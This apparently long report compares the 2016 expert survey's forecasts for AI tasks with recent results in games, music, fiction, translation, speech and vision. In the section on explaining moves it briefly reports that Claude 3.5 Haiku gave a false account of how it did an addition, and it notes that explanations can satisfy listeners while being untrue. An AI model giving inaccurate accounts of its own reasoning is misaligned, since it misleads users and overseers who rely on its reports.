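Two hours is still almost six times as long as the survey's 20-minute limit. A program would make only 18,000 decisions in 20 minutes, and one that starts with a blank network spends much of its early practice learning what the pixels show, so its score after two hours is a poor guide to its score after 20 minutes. The 26 games also leave out the ones that were hardest for learning programs when the test began, and half of them is only 13 games, compared with 29 for half of the standard list. On the other hand, a novice is a weaker opponent than a professional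 with two hours' practice.

No one seems to have run the test at 20 minutes. A large language model's result would be hard to interpret, because the model has probably read strategy guides for most Atari games. Speed could also be a problem, since at two seconds per decision the model could make only 600 decisions in 20 minutes unless the game paused between decisions. A program that has practiced on many other games might well succeed by now, so this item is untested rather than failed.

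A related task, which researchers forecast for 2034, is to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Grace and colleagues put that number at about 50,000 for Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself before it beat the version that defeated Lee 100–0, and nobody appears to have reached that level since with close to 50,000 games.

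### Games nobody has seen before

The broadest game task is to play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" about as well as a novice, after less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games first. Most of the progress on this task has come since March 2026.

The best evidence is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that Chollet (2026) designed to require no language or outside knowledge. The player sees a grid, learns which actions are available, and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The games are turn-based, and most have between six and ten levels. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions the player takes compared with people. According to documentation from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for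 any length of time without penalty.

Leading models scored below 1% in March. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Part of the jump came from giving the models more memory. ARC Prize's standard software passes on only the notes a model writes for itself. In a second setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model's best score in September was 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the fuller memory. With the fuller memory, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning setting was "none".

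The same change had already helped an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels when it retained its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the models had played under different conditions.

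*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2% using the standard software, while GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3%. Those scores are better for comparing companies' models, but the higher ones seem fairer for the survey item, because the item allows a lab to build whatever system it likes and human novices don't forget their reasoning after every move.

#### How the human scores compare

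People often fail to finish these games, though ARC Prize describes them as "100% solvable by humans". ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation invited 458 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and let them try each game once. At least two people finished each game, but only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games reached the end, and in one game only 2 of 12 players finished.

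ARC Prize bases its efficiency standard for each level on the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that this guarantees high human scores and makes machines look worse. If so, AI's results are even more impressive by the survey's standard, since an ordinary novice would score below 100%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Participants tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes per game, which is also close to the survey's time limit.

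ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need much more trial and error than people to solve the games.

#### Why these models learn faster than Atari programs

EfficientZero learns by making many small changes to the numbers in its network. The newer systems mostly keep the network unchanged and write down what they discover. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that tests a guess about a game with a short run of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The agent can use a rule as soon as it records it, while a network may need thousands of examples to learn the same rule.

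Frieder's agent runs an open model on one graphics card without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest. Good software can therefore help a fairly modest model perform well.

GPT-6 Astra does something similar when it can run code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a small program for finding routes. It then added one for combat and another for predicting where the patrols would go, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

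#### Commercial games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and involve no chance, whereas a game picked at random from a shop's catalogue could be a racing game, a shooter or a strategy game that takes an hour to explain. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which is far longer than any ARC puzzle. But FireRed's battles are turn-based, and the model was probably trained on many guides to the game, so its success is better evidence of persistence than of an ability to learn unfamiliar games.

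Tests on a wider range of games are older. AI GameStore, from early 2026, has 100 small games modelled on hits from Apple's App Store and Steam. The best models at the time scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of them. VideoGameBench, from 2025, uses commercial games from the 1990s. The best model tested completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time, and 1.6% of a version that paused the game until the model responded.

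Both results predate GPT-6, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months, so neither result shows what today's models can do. No published study seems to compare the newest models with novices playing the same unfamiliar games for ten minutes. Speed may be less of a problem than it looks, since the item limits "game time" and a lab could pause many single-player games between moves.

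AI can do this with small turn-based puzzles, but nobody has shown that it can do it with the much wider range of games the wording covers. The 50% date is still almost two years away, and if progress continues at this year's pace, AI will more likely than not succeed by then.

### Explaining a move to a layman

The last item is to explain a machine's moves in any computer game it plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

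The word "feels" makes the task much easier, because a machine can pass by satisfying the listener even if its explanation is false. Given a chess position, the move a chess program chose and the replies the program expected, a language model can write that the knight attacks the queen while guarding the king. Most beginners would probably be content with that. Levermore counted the item as met in early 2023, which seems generous, since chatbots then often lost track of the pieces. Current models are much more reliable, and the task is very probably feasible now for most games. But nobody seems to have asked ordinary people to rate explanations across a wide range of games, which the wording requires.

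The explanation may not give the real reason for a move. A chess program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero plays a move because its search, guided by a neural network, favoured that move over the others. The program doesn't use sentences about queens or kings to choose, so a language model's commentary afterwards is a guess at the reason.

The same problem can arise when one model both acts and explains. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, not the method it had used.

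Notes that a model writes before it moves are better evidence, because it then uses them. In one puzzle, GPT-6 Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. A layman would need that translated, though, and the model scored highest when it also retained reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

A researcher can check an explanation by changing something it mentions. If the explanation for a chess program's knight move is that it attacks the queen, the researcher can put the queen on another square and run the program again. If the program still makes the same move, attacking the queen was not the whole reason for it.

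## Hit songs, imitated artists and a best-selling novel

In the survey's three creative tasks, too, a machine succeeds by satisfying listeners or readers. One is to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as a complete audio file. Another is to produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The third is to write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list.

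The 2016 forecasts gave AI even odds of producing a song that imitates a particular artist by March 2027, a hit song by October 2027 and a best-selling novel by 2049. According to The Decoder, the date for the novel moved to around 2038 in the 2022 survey and around 2030 a year later. When Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from those two rounds, the novel forecast had moved 6.1 years earlier (p = 0.0038), and no other task had a smaller p-value. The two song forecasts moved about two and a half years earlier, but with p-values of 0.096 and 0.165, those shifts could easily be noise.

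### How a machine makes a whole song

The best-known song generators, Suno and Udio, turn a written description and some lyrics into a finished recording. Their makers publish little about how the systems work, but MusicGen, an open system that Meta released in 2023, illustrates one common method.

A three-minute recording at 32,000 samples a second contains 5.76 million numbers, far too many for a model to generate one at a time. So one network, called a codec, learns to compress sound into a much shorter list of codes and to rebuild the sound from them. MusicGen's codec uses four codes at each of 50 steps a second, or 180 × 50 × 4 = 36,000 codes for three minutes. A second network, which works much like a chatbot, learns from labelled recordings to predict the next codes from the earlier ones and a description of the music. To make new music, it generates a sequence of codes, and the codec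 turns them into sound.

MusicGen doesn't generate vocals, but commercial systems produce the tune, voice and instruments together. The survey's requirement of a complete audio file probably sounded strict in 2016, but it is now the easy part of the task. Because nobody using these systems has to write a melody or record a take, it can be hard to establish afterwards what the credited artist did.

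### Which charts AI songs have reached

"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, seems to be the AI song that has come closest to the US Top 40. It peaked at No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, which combines streams, radio play and sales. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) and Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* both call it the first AI record on that chart.

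Fenix Flexin denied for months that AI had made the song. Catlin (2026) reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that the rapper eventually admitted to using AI, though not "with the recording process". The producer Medasin had already shown how easily the program Treblo could reproduce the song's vocal style, and had found Treblo's former name in the filename of an early snippet. Fenix Flexin answered by posting the song's separate vocal and instrumental tracks. Medasin replied that software can split any finished song into such tracks, and that the rapper had layered his own voice over Treblo's output to make it look real.

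Treblo then released a tool that detects its own music. Stereogum uploaded "Rubberz" and got the result "Very likely Treblo". Treblo says the tool's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, though the company had an interest in claiming credit for a hit. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that AI generated most of the song. But a person chose that output, added vocals, had it mixed and released it to an existing audience.

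Other chart entries are less impressive than they sound. In 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the virtual country singer Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. That chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy, and a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Sportskeeda reported that Xania Monet, another virtual singer, reached several Billboard charts that year, including Hot R&B Songs and Adult R&B Airplay. The airplay chart is better evidence, because radio stations had to choose to play the song. However, a human poet, Telisha Jones, writes Monet's lyrics and feeds them into Suno.

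AI-generated songs have charted higher abroad. In November 2026 an AI-generated ballad was No. 1 for three days in a row on the chart of Melon, a large South Korean streaming service, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026). The fee would be zero even if a person had written the words, because Korea's main songwriters' society has refused since 2025 to register songs made with any AI, so the headline doesn't establish that the song had no human writer.

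In May 2026, a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums reached No. 2 on Australia's chart for local singles, where it spent 16 weeks in the top 20, according to I-100's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. Its success doesn't show whether AI can compose, since the song was already a worldwide hit in 1989.

### Quality, fame and luck

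In an experiment published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tried to measure how much luck contributes to a song's chart position. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs' names. The rest were split into eight groups, and each group could see how often its own members had downloaded each song.

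The songs that people liked best without such information rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th on its own merits came first in one group and 40th in another. So a song needs a certain level of quality to become a hit, but many songs that reach that level still fail.

The survey item's wording is "good enough to reach" the Top 40, so a song could qualify without ever charting. Because the survey is only about what is feasible, a lab could meet the item without paying for promotion or having a famous singer release its song, as long as the song was as good as those in the Top 40.

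Fame and luck can lift a mediocre song as well as hold back a good one, however, so the success of "Rubberz" may not reflect its quality. The song had a known rapper behind it and months of publicity from the dispute over how it was made. *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer* (Wexler, 2026) describes another AI-made song that became an internet obsession. People may have shared it partly because it was made by AI, and that curiosity will presumably fade as AI songs become ordinary.

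AI songs also face obstacles that human ones don't. One listener quoted by Sportskeeda thought "Walk My Walk" was "pretty damn good" but said that knowing AI had made it "just kills it for me". In July 2026 the three largest record companies proposed that charts admit a song only if it is mainly human work, uses licensed AI tools and is free of streaming fraud, ArtistDirect reported. Australia's chart went further at the end of August, barring wholly AI-generated tracks and requiring that humans write each song and perform its lead vocal and main instruments.

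If other countries adopt similar rules, the absence of AI songs from the charts will no longer be evidence that they aren't good enough. It also won't show that AI had no part in the songs that do chart. Hypebot's opinion piece *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that the new rules cover recordings and ignore AI-assisted writing, which nobody can check. A person could sing a song written entirely by AI, but that would not meet the survey item, which requires the machine to produce the audio.

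### Uploads, streams and blind listening tests

AI's share of new music is far larger than its share of listening. News Radio KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music ‘stealing’ the charts* (2026) cited an August figure from the streaming service Deezer that AI made up about 44% of daily "downloads", presumably meaning uploads. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reported that the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, meaning that bots played them to collect royalties.

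The gap between AI tracks' share of uploads and their share of streams doesn't prove that the songs are bad. The two shares aren't directly comparable, since streams cover decades of famous recordings while uploads cover only what arrived that day. Most new songs by humans also find almost no listeners, and Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. The item requires only one very good song, and the quality of the average upload is a poor guide to the quality of the best. At Deezer's October rate, people upload over 30 million AI tracks a year, and the best of them reached No. 58.

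Blind tests remove the effects of fame and labels. In late 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and asked which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer, which paid for the survey, announced that 97% of them couldn't tell. If a person had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass, someone guessing at random would fail 1 − (½)³ = 87.5% of the time, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Still, the listeners did worse than chance, which suggests that many of them took AI tracks for human ones.

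Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). Participants heard pairs of songs, one human and one that ordinary users had made with Suno, and had to pick out the AI song. With unrelated songs, they did little better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right about two-thirds of the time, and they often cited the voice or technical flaws. So casual listeners in 2025 could mistake AI music for human music, but attentive listeners could still often identify it when they had a similar human song for comparison.

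Neither test measured whether people liked the songs as much as Top 40 hits. The evidence that they do comes from the charts, and the strongest example is the Melon ballad. A leading lab could also generate thousands of songs, play them to panels of listeners and keep only the favourite, which is a large advantage over any human songwriter. The Top 40 task is very probably feasible already, about a year before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance, although no AI song has yet been in the US Top 40.

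### A new song by Taylor Swift

Imitating a particular artist is harder than making a generic pop song, because experienced listeners know the artist's voice, favourite chord changes and usual subjects. The voice was the first part to become convincing. In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to be a duet by Drake and The Weeknd. Millions of people heard it before Universal, their record company, had it taken down.

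Ghostwriter wrote and sang "Heart on My Sleeve", and AI only changed the voice. Voice-conversion software separates the words, pitch and timing of a performance from the tone of the singer's voice, then rebuilds the performance with another person's tone. The survey item requires the machine to produce the whole song, so "Heart on My Sleeve" would not count, even if it fooled many people.

A lab could add the missing part by training a song generator further on one artist's recordings, or by generating a song in the right style and then converting the voice. The obstacles are mostly legal. Commercial generators block requests that name an artist, and ArtistDirect notes that Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their music without permission. Under the survey's definition, the risk of a lawsuit doesn't make the task less feasible.

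Nobody seems to have published a proper test, and one would be hard to arrange. Fans recognise everything their favourite singer has released, so the experimenter would need genuine songs that nobody outside the studio has heard. That would require the artist's help, which Taylor Swift is unlikely to give. This item is probably feasible, but without such a test, AI has not been shown to meet it as worded. The lyrics may be the weak point, since Swift's keenest fans look for references to events in her life and would notice if these were vague or wrong.

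### Short fiction in blind comparisons

AI could write a respectable school essay (another survey item) well before it could write fiction that experts liked. Early language models clearly lost to professional writers in two studies. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024) compared their stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron.

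The results became mixed in 2025. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories on a blog, four by GPT-5 and four by published fantasy writers, and asked readers to rate them and guess which were which. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the strongest evidence so far that AI can write good literary prose.

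| Comparison | Length of each piece | Judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots and *New Yorker* stories | about 1,400 words | 10 creative-writing experts | AI stories passed a third to a tenth as many tests of creativity |
| GPT-4 and Patricio Pron | about 600 words | literary critics and scholars | Pron won clearly |
| GPT-5 and fantasy novelists | about 350 words | hundreds of blog readers | Readers guessed poorly and rated the AI stories slightly higher |
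| Prompted chatbots and trained writers | up to 450 words | 159 experts and lay readers | Experts strongly preferred the humans |
| ChatGPT trained on one author's books, and trained writers | up to 450 words | the same 159 | Experts preferred the AI |

The last two rows come from the same experiment. Graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and several chatbots each wrote passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples, the odds ratio for experts' judgments of quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and anything lower favours the humans. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Software that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the chatbots' earlier passages but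 only 3% of the new ones.

The stale phrasing that people associate with chatbots seems to come largely from their training as helpful assistants, and a little more training on good prose can remove it. The comparison was a bit unfair to the humans, though, because they were imitating someone else rather than writing their own best work.

### From a passage to a novel

A typical novel is about 90,000 words long, or 200 passages of the length in that experiment, but writing 200 good passages isn't enough to make a good novel.

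The passages have to be consistent. A brother who dies in chapter 3 can't telephone in chapter 20, and a detective can't use a clue that the reader has never seen. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the book. A story with three scenes has three pairs that might conflict, while a novel with 30 chapters has 435. Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they no longer lose the early chapters entirely, but they still have to identify which of thousands of details matter on a given page. Writers who use AI for books usually have it draft an outline first, keep a running record of characters and events, and check each new chapter against that record.

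Variety is a less obvious problem. A reader may enjoy a certain kind of simile once in 450 words but will be tired of it by the fiftieth time. Language models tend to return to the same ideas. In *Echoes in AI* (2024), Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 continue a very short Kafka story, in which a man asks a policeman the way, 100 times. In about half the continuations, the policeman told the man to take the second left. Human authors have habits too, but a best-selling novel usually needs a few surprises.

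Novelists also revise their drafts, for example by cutting two chapters when they notice that the middle drags. An AI can criticise and rewrite its own draft, but it has no reliable way to tell whether the new version is better. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but the only real way to find out whether a chapter is dull is to see if it bores a reader.

Such tests are expensive, which may be why nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of full-length novels. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word book takes six hours to read. If 159 judges each read one human and one AI novel, they would need about 1,900 hours in total. A rich lab could easily afford this, but most researchers who study creative writing could not.

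### Books that have sold

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that a romance writer who uses the name Coral Hart had produced more than 200 novels with AI in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies per book, while a novel usually has to sell several thousand copies in a week to make the newspaper's best-seller list.

Writers have done better when AI played a smaller part. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese literary award, in January 2024, and then revealed that about 5% of the winning novel came word for word from ChatGPT. Much of that was dialogue for an AI in the story. Her win is evidence that a good novelist can use a chatbot well, though it provides little evidence that a chatbot can write a novel.

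No book known to be written mainly by AI appears to have made the New York Times best-seller list. There might be one that nobody has identified, because a successful author who had used AI this way would have strong reasons to hide it, as Fenix Flexin did.

Fame also matters at least as much for books as for songs. In 2013 a crime novel by an unknown writer called Robert Galbraith sold about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain in its first three months. When a newspaper revealed that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling, it went straight to the top of the best-seller lists. The novel had been "good enough" in the survey's sense from the start, despite its low early sales. Coral Hart's low sales per book are therefore weak evidence about quality, especially since someone who publishes about four novels a week can't promote or revise any of them much.

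The best-seller list also regularly includes thrillers and romances with familiar plots and plain prose, which should suit a machine better than the literary fiction in most of the experiments. A lab that trained a model on such books, had it write hundreds of drafts and paid readers to choose among them would more likely than not have a good enough novel within a year. This is a guess based on results with short passages and on general progress, because AI has written whole novels but nobody has shown that one is of best-seller quality. If the guess is right, the 2016 forecast for this task was more than 20 years too late.

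## Language, speech and vision tasks that came roughly on time

Researchers forecast similar dates for the survey's text, speech and image tasks as for its robot tasks, and AI did most of the text, speech and image tasks within about three years of those dates, usually early. In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Levermore counted five of the ten due tasks in this group as met: the three kinds of question answering, grouping images and transcription.

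| Task | 50% date, 2016 survey | Main evidence | When AI met it | Against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions, using the web | August 2023 | Chatbots with web search roughly matched people on a hard quiz | 2023–2025 | Six months early to 18 months late |
| Open-ended factual questions, using the web | March 2026 | Judges preferred a browsing GPT-3 to people with the same browser | 2021–2023 | Three to four years early |
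| Questions with no settled answer | June 2026 | Levermore's verdict on early chatbots | By early 2023 | Over three years early |
| High-school history essay | January 2026 | GPT-4 earned the top mark in a history exam with two essays | 2023 | Almost three years early |
| Translation, at an untrained bilingual's level | June 2024 | AI outscored the human translation in three expert-graded language pairs | 2023–2024 | About on time |
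| Transcription of accented speech in noise | March 2024 | Whisper beat human listeners in most kinds of noise | 2022–2024, less certain for accents | About on time |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | June 2025 | Listeners took cloned voices for human almost as often as real ones | Probably by 2025, but untested on experts | About on time |
| Grouping unseen kinds of object | October 2023 | About 90% accuracy on new categories | 2021 | Two years early |
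| Recognising an object from one image | October 2025 | High scores, but only on multiple-choice tests | Untested as worded | Unclear |
| Translating a language learned from subtitled films | June 2026 | None under the survey's conditions | Untested, overtaken by other methods | Unclear |

The date for grouping images comes from the full forecast table by Grace and colleagues, which gives 7.4 years. That puts it well before June 2026, the limit inferred from their count of tasks.

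Respondents to the later surveys noticed the progress. When Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023, forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks in both surveys had moved earlier with a p-value below 0.05. Five of those seven tasks involved language, speech or vision. The forecast for answering questions with no settled answer moved 5 years earlier, and those for transcription and subtitle-only translation each moved by about 2.7 years.

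### Questions answered from the web

One task in the survey is to answer any "easily Googleable" question better than an expert with internet access. One example is how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. Even this answer depends on whether introduced wall lizards count along with the three native species.

AI surpassed ordinary people early at answering open-ended questions. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote pages. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those of non-experts using the same browser. In 2023 Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT with doctors who had answered health questions on Reddit, and health professionals preferred the chatbot in 79% of their evaluations. The doctors were unpaid volunteers who wrote much shorter replies, so the result somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage.

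The best comparison for short factual questions is SimpleQA, a quiz that OpenAI released in 2024 and deliberately filled with questions GPT-4 got wrong. People with web access agreed with the answer key about 94% of the time. GPT-4o scored 38% from memory and 90% with web search, and by early 2025 Perplexity's research tool had scored 94%. "Easily Googleable" questions are easier than these, so Levermore's judgment that AI had met the item by early 2023 is plausible, though a little generous.

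Models are much less reliable when they answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge on many subjects, measures how often they guess. Its "hallucination rate" h is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a model that always guesses scores 100%. If a is the share it answered correctly, the share of all questions with a wrong answer is

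W = h(1 − a)

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports 39% accuracy for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64% on the remaining questions. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, and Grok 4 about 39%.

The rate has not fallen steadily since then. It fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Guessing isn't inevitable, since the same company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

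These figures are weak evidence against the survey item, because the test measures what a model has stored in its network, while the item lets it look things up. They matter when a chatbot answers without searching, or searches and finds nothing useful. Chatbots also make errors with web access. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. AI has met the two web items as worded, but its answers are not reliable.

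The third kind of question has no definite answer, and the survey requires only "good answers". Chatbots could give these by early 2023. For example, a chatbot asked whether the thylacine is extinct can explain that the last known thylacine died in 1936 and that nobody has confirmed a sighting since.

### A history essay with a high grade

Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet write the history essay. GPT-4 came out the next month and earned a 5, the highest mark, on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which American students take at the end of high school. Two essays make up 40% of that exam. Later that year, 111 teachers in a study by Herbold and colleagues rated GPT-4's essays on other subjects higher than those of high-school students.

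The essay must also pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these detectors looked for copied passages, and a newly generated essay usually passes that check. Many schools now also use software that looks for AI writing, and an ordinary chatbot's essay may well fail that check. A lab could probably fix this with extra training on human writing. In the experiment with award-winning authors' styles, such training hid almost all the AI passages from a detector of this kind.

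### Translation across most types of text

The translation item sets a modest standard, requiring a machine to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation". The machine must do this for "most types of text" and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

The strongest evidence comes from WMT, an annual contest for translation software. Experts mark the errors in each translation and rate their severity. They also grade a human translation this way, without assuming it is correct. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, it ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, while two human translations from English to German ranked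 sixth and ninth of 19.

Some of the human translations were poor, which makes the machines look better. In the 2023 contest from Chinese to English, experts found errors in 87% of the human-translated segments, and the human translation ranked 12th of 16. In 2024 the share of segments with errors was between 19% and 42%, so poor human translations explain less of that year's result. But the contest is in one respect a harder test than the survey's, because its human translations generally come from paid translators, who should do better than an untrained bilingual.

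*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that are hard for leading systems. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a word for "nurses" that implies women. A Czech speaker with no training as a translator would probably notice that *sestry* is the wrong word for two men.

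But the contributors chose these inputs because machines fail on them, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that they don't represent what a typical user experiences. A system can be better than an amateur on average and still occasionally make a mistake that no amateur would. People remember those mistakes, which may be why the public still distrusts machine translation.

It is least clear whether AI meets the "most types of text" condition. Kim and colleagues' benchmark draws on news, social media, speech and literature, but not on contracts, medical leaflets or poems. But an untrained bilingual would struggle with those too, and modern language models have been trained on many of them. AI has very probably met this item as worded for the most popular languages. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, the forum version of Levermore's assessment, counted it as met, though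 Levermore did not. The 2024 contest results suggest that it was feasible by the forecast date of June 2024.

### Accented speech in a noisy room

Researchers usually measure transcription by the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number left out, I the number added and N the number actually spoken. A transcript of 100 words with three wrong, one missing and one added has a rate of 5%.

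A few months after the 2016 survey, Microsoft reported that its software matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations, with an error rate of 5.9%. Software took longer to handle noise and accents. OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared it with native British listeners on speech in artificial noise, through face masks and in a noisy pub. The large version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except the pub.

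The forum commenter also disagreed with Levermore here, counting transcription as unmet because machines could not match the best human transcribers. The survey's standard is only "a typical human", which Whisper comes much closer to meeting.

The case is weaker for accented speech. Accents greatly reduced the performance of one of the telephone agents in τ-Voice, but people also find unfamiliar accents hard, and the test had no human listeners for comparison. Machines also make some errors that people don't. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said.

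AI has therefore met the forecast for noisy speech, and probably for common accents. Few tests have compared AI with people on strong regional accents in a crowded room.

### Reading aloud

The speech task requires a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor's. Microsoft's NaturalSpeech came close in 2022. On a scale from −3 to 3, listeners rated its sentences 0.01 below recordings of the woman whose voice it had learned, a difference that was not statistically significant. But she was a volunteer audiobook reader rather than a voice actor, and the samples were single sentences.

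Lavan and colleagues (2025) played short clips to ordinary listeners, who judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real ones to be human. The clones were nearly as convincing, partly because people doubted the real voices. AI has probably met this forecast for short, neutral passages. But nobody seems to have run the same test with sound engineers or casting directors, or with a long, dramatic passage in which an actor has to build tension and give each character a voice.

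### New objects in pictures

In the grouping task, a system gets labelled pictures of some kinds of object and must then sort unlabelled pictures of completely different kinds into groups. A neural network trained on the labelled pictures turns each new picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar things, and software then looks for clusters among the lists. Fini and colleagues (2021) trained on 882 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorted pictures from 30 others with about 90% accuracy. They gave the system the number of groups to find, which made the task easier but is consistent with the survey's wording.

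The standard is higher for recognising an object from one image. After seeing one picture of a platypus, the machine must recognise platypuses in nature photographs "in a wide variety of settings" as well as a typical person can. It is allowed to train on labelled images of other objects.

In the usual laboratory test, the system is given one picture of each of five new objects and must identify which of the five appears in another picture. Hu and colleagues (2022) reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But real scenes don't come with five choices, and their network had already been trained on unlabelled pictures of the supposedly new objects. Current models have the same problem on a larger scale. They recognise a platypus easily, but they were trained on thousands of captioned pictures of platypuses.

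A fair test would use objects that didn't exist when the system was trained, such as newly made toys. The photographs would show them half-hidden, from behind and in bad light, and people would attempt the same pictures. No one appears to have published such a comparison. Face-recognition systems have long done something similar to this task from a single photograph, but only for faces. Judging from related successes, the general task is probably feasible now.

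### A new language from subtitled films

The most unusual language task is to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from an unlimited supply of films "with subtitles in the new language". The system may use ordinary training data for other languages. On the natural reading, the actors speak the new language and the subtitles transcribe it, so the system has to work out what the words mean without any translations.

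The first step, turning speech into text, should be fairly easy. At about 10,000 words of dialogue per film, 10,000 films would provide 100 million words and some 20,000 hours of sound. In 2023 Meta trained a system to transcribe more than 1,100 languages using an average of about 32 hours of recordings per language, mostly readings of the New Testament.

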